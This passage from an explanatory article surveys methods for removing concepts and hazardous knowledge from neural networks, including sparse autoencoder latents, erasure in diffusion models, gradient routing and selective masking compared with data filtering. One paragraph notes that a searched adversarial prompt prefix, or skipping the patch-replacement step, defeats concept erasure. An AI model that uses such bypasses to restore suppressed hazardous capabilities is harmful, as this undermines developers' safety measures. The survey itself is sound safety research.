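Suppose a feature has a neuron to itself and active values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each time it is active, storing it adds λ/2 to the penalty on average, while dropping it would add a third of its importance to the error. Storing it therefore lowers the total loss only if its importance is above roughly 1.5λ. A feature that lies diagonally across two neurons incurs 1.41 times the penalty, so the penalty also pushes features onto the neuron axes.

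The loss is higher with this penalty because the network gives up its less important features. The penalty also doesn't discourage two features from sharing a neuron in opposite directions. This fits what Lecomte and colleagues found in networks trained with such a penalty, where some features formed antipodal pairs even though other neurons were free.

For a fixed number of neurons, giving up superposition could make a language model much worse, because many of its features are rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the main constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its experts on each input, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. If a model computed only its active neurons, it could replace a neuron shared by five features with five separate neurons with little extra computation. Elhage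 and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, but did not claim they would solve the problem.

They also suggested adversarial training, but Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increases the estimated number of features in use.

### Finding the directions afterwards

Searching for directions in a finished model doesn't harm its performance, but nobody knows in advance how many to look for. The search also requires a huge amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues imagined breaking down the activations of millions of neurons over billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons. Sparse autoencoders have since made the search practical for commercial models, though their latents don't always match the model's features.

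The best-known success at removing something through latents is the experiment described earlier with a classifier that relied on gender to predict people's professions. It comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, who call the method SHIFT. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

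| Change to the classifier | Profession correct | Answers that match gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Switch off 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Switch off 55 latents, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrain on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Train on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

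The row with retraining is the most informative, because the retrained classifier hardly used gender even though gender still predicted every answer in the training data. Switching off the latents must have made gender harder to read than profession. Marks and colleagues didn't train a new probe to look for gender, so some of it may have remained. The person choosing the latents needed only descriptions of what each latent responds to, not balanced data. This wouldn't have worked with neurons, because almost none of them had a recognisable meaning.

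In the larger Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing between two professions. The result also depends on the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a narrow field to pick up rarer concepts, and reported that SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 12.5% higher than with a general dictionary. But it used balanced data to choose which latents to switch off, which gives up one of SHIFT's main advantages.

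Switching off a latent removes a concept cleanly only if the latent and the concept match. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten latents shared one property with two possible values, so deleting one of them would have left most of it. A small dictionary may instead merge correlated features into one latent, and deleting that latent would damage a concept that was supposed to stay. A dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a concept can remain there even if every matching latent is off.

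### Erasing objects from pictures

In image generators, researchers often multiply a latent by a negative number, rather than just switching it off, to push the activations away from the concept. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoders this way in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. An AI model found visible defects, such as grey blobs, in 43 to 61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1 to 2% when nothing was erased. Human judges, who saw a sample of 150 images, found defects more often. For one method, they found them in 91% of the edited pictures they saw, compared with 40% for the AI model.

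The defects probably arise because these edits produce activations that did not occur in the generator's training. At typical settings, between 19% and 84% of the edited values fell outside their original range. Milder edits caused fewer defects but often left the object in the picture.

Cassano and colleagues then used the latents only to find the object. A generator keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture. When the latents detected a horse in a patch, for example, the researchers replaced that patch's activations with those of a randomly chosen patch without a horse. This reduced the defect rate to between 8 and 23%. They also had to replace the activations of neighboring patches, because information about the object had spread to them. Without this step, the removal rate with one autoencoder fell from 85% to 49%.

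The table compares several methods on a standard test with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles:

| Method | Target object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SAE latents, with patch replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| SAEmnesia latents, with negative multipliers | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAeUron latents, with negative multipliers | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
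| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD, which fine-tunes the model | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

Latents can therefore compete with methods that change the weights, at least on this test, but these scores don't account for the defects. Patch replacement also suppresses the concept rather than deleting it. The generator's weights stay the same, so anyone who has the model can skip the replacement step. Even with that step in place, a search for a misleading prefix to the prompt reduced the removal rate from 91% to 56% with one autoencoder and from 85% to 28% with another. *PEAK* (2026) tries to make the removal last by using sparse latents to guide changes to the weights.

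Evidence from language models is also discouraging, although it concerns steering more than unlearning. Cassano and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which steering with latents performed far worse than ordinary prompting or fine-tuning. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who made a model refuse more harmful requests by changing its latents. The model's scores on unrelated tests fell no matter which latents were changed. This suggests that the intervention itself caused the damage, since damage from overlap should depend on which concept is edited.

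### Finding the weights

Another option is to find the weights that hold a piece of knowledge and change only those. The evidence that this works is mixed. Phillip Guo and colleagues reported more robust unlearning when they edited only the parts of a language model that look up a fact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such methods select the weights that have to change.

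SalUn's good scores in the table don't show that it localised the concept. A fair test would compare the weights it chose with randomly chosen ones, which did just as well in the image classifiers of Habbati and colleagues. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suspect that it is very hard to find the exact part of a trained network responsible for a task. They cite work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers pruned the parts that seemed to hold it.

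In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) look for directions within each layer's weights. They take the change that training made to the weights and subtract the part that acts on the forget set. To find this part, they collect the layer's inputs for the forget and retain sets and record the few main directions of each. The subtraction should cancel what the layer learned along the forget directions while having little effect along the retain directions.

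A simplified case shows how this handles overlap. Suppose that each set has only one direction, ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, and r is the weight given to protecting the retain set. Leaving out a further penalty on the size of the correction, the best correction cancels this fraction of the learned change:

1 / (1 + rρ²)

With r = 1, the correction cancels all of it at right angles, 80% at 120 degrees and half for an antipodal pair. A user can scale the correction up to forget more, but this also does more damage to the retain set, so the method doesn't avoid the tradeoff.

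More distinctively, the method can measure the overlap before anyone edits the model. A class of pictures often has directions of its own, but a random selection of training pictures doesn't, so Tang and colleagues can flag a request to remove one as something their method can't do. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers and ran only a preliminary experiment on a language model, which had 3 billion parameters.

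When two concepts share content, it isn't obvious what removing one of them should take out. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that should forget dinosaurs but still recognise wolves. Its method suppresses features that only dinosaurs have and keeps those that the two animals share. It retrains the classifier with substitute labels for the dinosaur pictures, and chooses those labels using a model that judges how similar the classes are. The approach suits shared content, but it may not delete the target. Tang and colleagues found that other relabelling methods left the forgotten class easy to separate from the rest.

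### Choosing where a model learns something

All these methods have to find a concept after training has mixed it with others. Gradient routing, the method of Cloud and colleagues, instead sets in advance where the network will learn the concept. During training, masks on the gradients control which examples can change which parts of the network. After training, researchers delete the part reserved for the unwanted examples.

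Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, let 5 to 9 shape only the other 16, and added a penalty on the size of the code. A separate decoder given only the second half of the code could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. By contrast, when they trained an ordinary network on only one of the two groups, its code still contained enough information to rebuild the other.

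In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension in most of the layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They suggest that this absorption happens because the reserved part of the network already reduces the model's errors on related text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it means that the labels don't fully determine what a later deletion will remove.

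For absorption to work, the reserved part has to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a design that sends labelled text to one expert and all other text to another. They wanted to remove what a small model had learned from stories about forests and trees. When even a few of those stories were unlabelled, deleting the expert for labelled text failed, because the other expert had learned about forests from the unlabelled stories. In that case, gradient routing removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also harmed the model's performance on other stories more.

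Cloud and colleagues' largest test had a model with 0.7 billion parameters and used only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccines". Deleting the reserved neurons at first hurt the model's predictions slightly more on ordinary web text than on text about hazardous biology. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to bring the biology back by training on two examples. The removal proved selective but far from complete. The loss remained 0.18 higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the typical probability of the correct next word was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on ordinary text.

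### Selective masking compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The earlier method let labelled text change some weights outside the reserved part and disrupted training more. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier method ended up performing about as well as a model trained on filtered data did after a fifth of its training.

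The obvious alternative is to leave the unwanted text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters, one that removed articles on biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less computation, so a high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an ordinary model again:

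| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | Other subjects | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | -10% | 85 million tokens |
| Filter out biology and adjacent subjects | 96% | 67% | -15% | 92 million tokens |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the computation they saved on more text about other subjects.

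Masking removed the most biology, leaving only what an ordinary model would learn with 1% of the computation, compared with 5% for the simpler filter. But it also did much more damage to the adjacent subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still offers the better trade-off, because it removes more biology at any given level of performance on those subjects. Their comparison uses filtered models from earlier in training, which had learned less about every subject. Someone choosing between finished models would have to decide whether removing more biology is worth the lost chemistry and medicine.

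The relearning results are strong evidence of deletion. To catch up, the masked model needed about two thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million. A model unlearned with RMU, which is applied after training, needed only 13 million. Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning might come from being weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at other subjects, its relearning curve eventually met that of the model trained without biology articles.

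### When the labels are wrong

Filtering works best with perfect labels, but real labels are far from perfect because hazardous passages turn up inside harmless documents and checking everything by hand is too expensive. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that identified 98% of the hazardous biology text. However, only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

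Shilov and colleagues tested how much missed text matters by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under 1 million tokens. If they had filtered the training data instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million. In their largest model, the share that leaked into the rest of the network stayed between 0.5% and 2%, even when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

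The leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If this continued, masking would become more attractive for large models, but commercial models are thousands of times bigger than these. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Biology and chemistry share far more, and Shilov and colleagues didn't measure leakage between them. They judged removal by the loss because their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. They also expect that a model without the knowledge could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt, as happens with filtered models.

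### Choosing the concept before training

Filtering, gradient routing and selective masking all require developers to choose the concept before training. This may be practical for biological weapons, which developers already know they want to exclude. It doesn't help with a person who asks next year for their data to be removed, or with a danger that nobody has noticed yet. A developer could reserve parts of the network for many subjects, but each subject would need its own labels.

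Masking has one advantage over filtering, which is that a single training run can produce two models. Developers could give the full model to vetted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. But with the settings that removed biology best, the full model was also poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% even before the deletion. Looser masking reduced the full model's penalty to 30%. Deletion then raised it to 88%, which was somewhat less forgetting than filtering achieved.

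*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid the early choice by moving hazardous knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Its method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject and then deletes them. Selective masking alone removed little of the hazardous knowledge from the old experts, because it stops them from learning new material but doesn't remove what they learned before. With masking alone, the model still correctly answered 68.4% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge after the deletion.

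REX therefore also masks the new experts on ordinary text and trains the model to route the two kinds of text differently. The full method left less hazardous knowledge than any version missing a part, though the model still needed a final round of unlearning to suppress what remained. Used alone, that final step lowered scores on the hazardous questions but left knowledge of adjacent subjects in place, while deleting the experts also removed some of that adjacent knowledge. This may mean that deletion removed the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly, but it is also a loss for anyone who wanted to keep the adjacent subjects.
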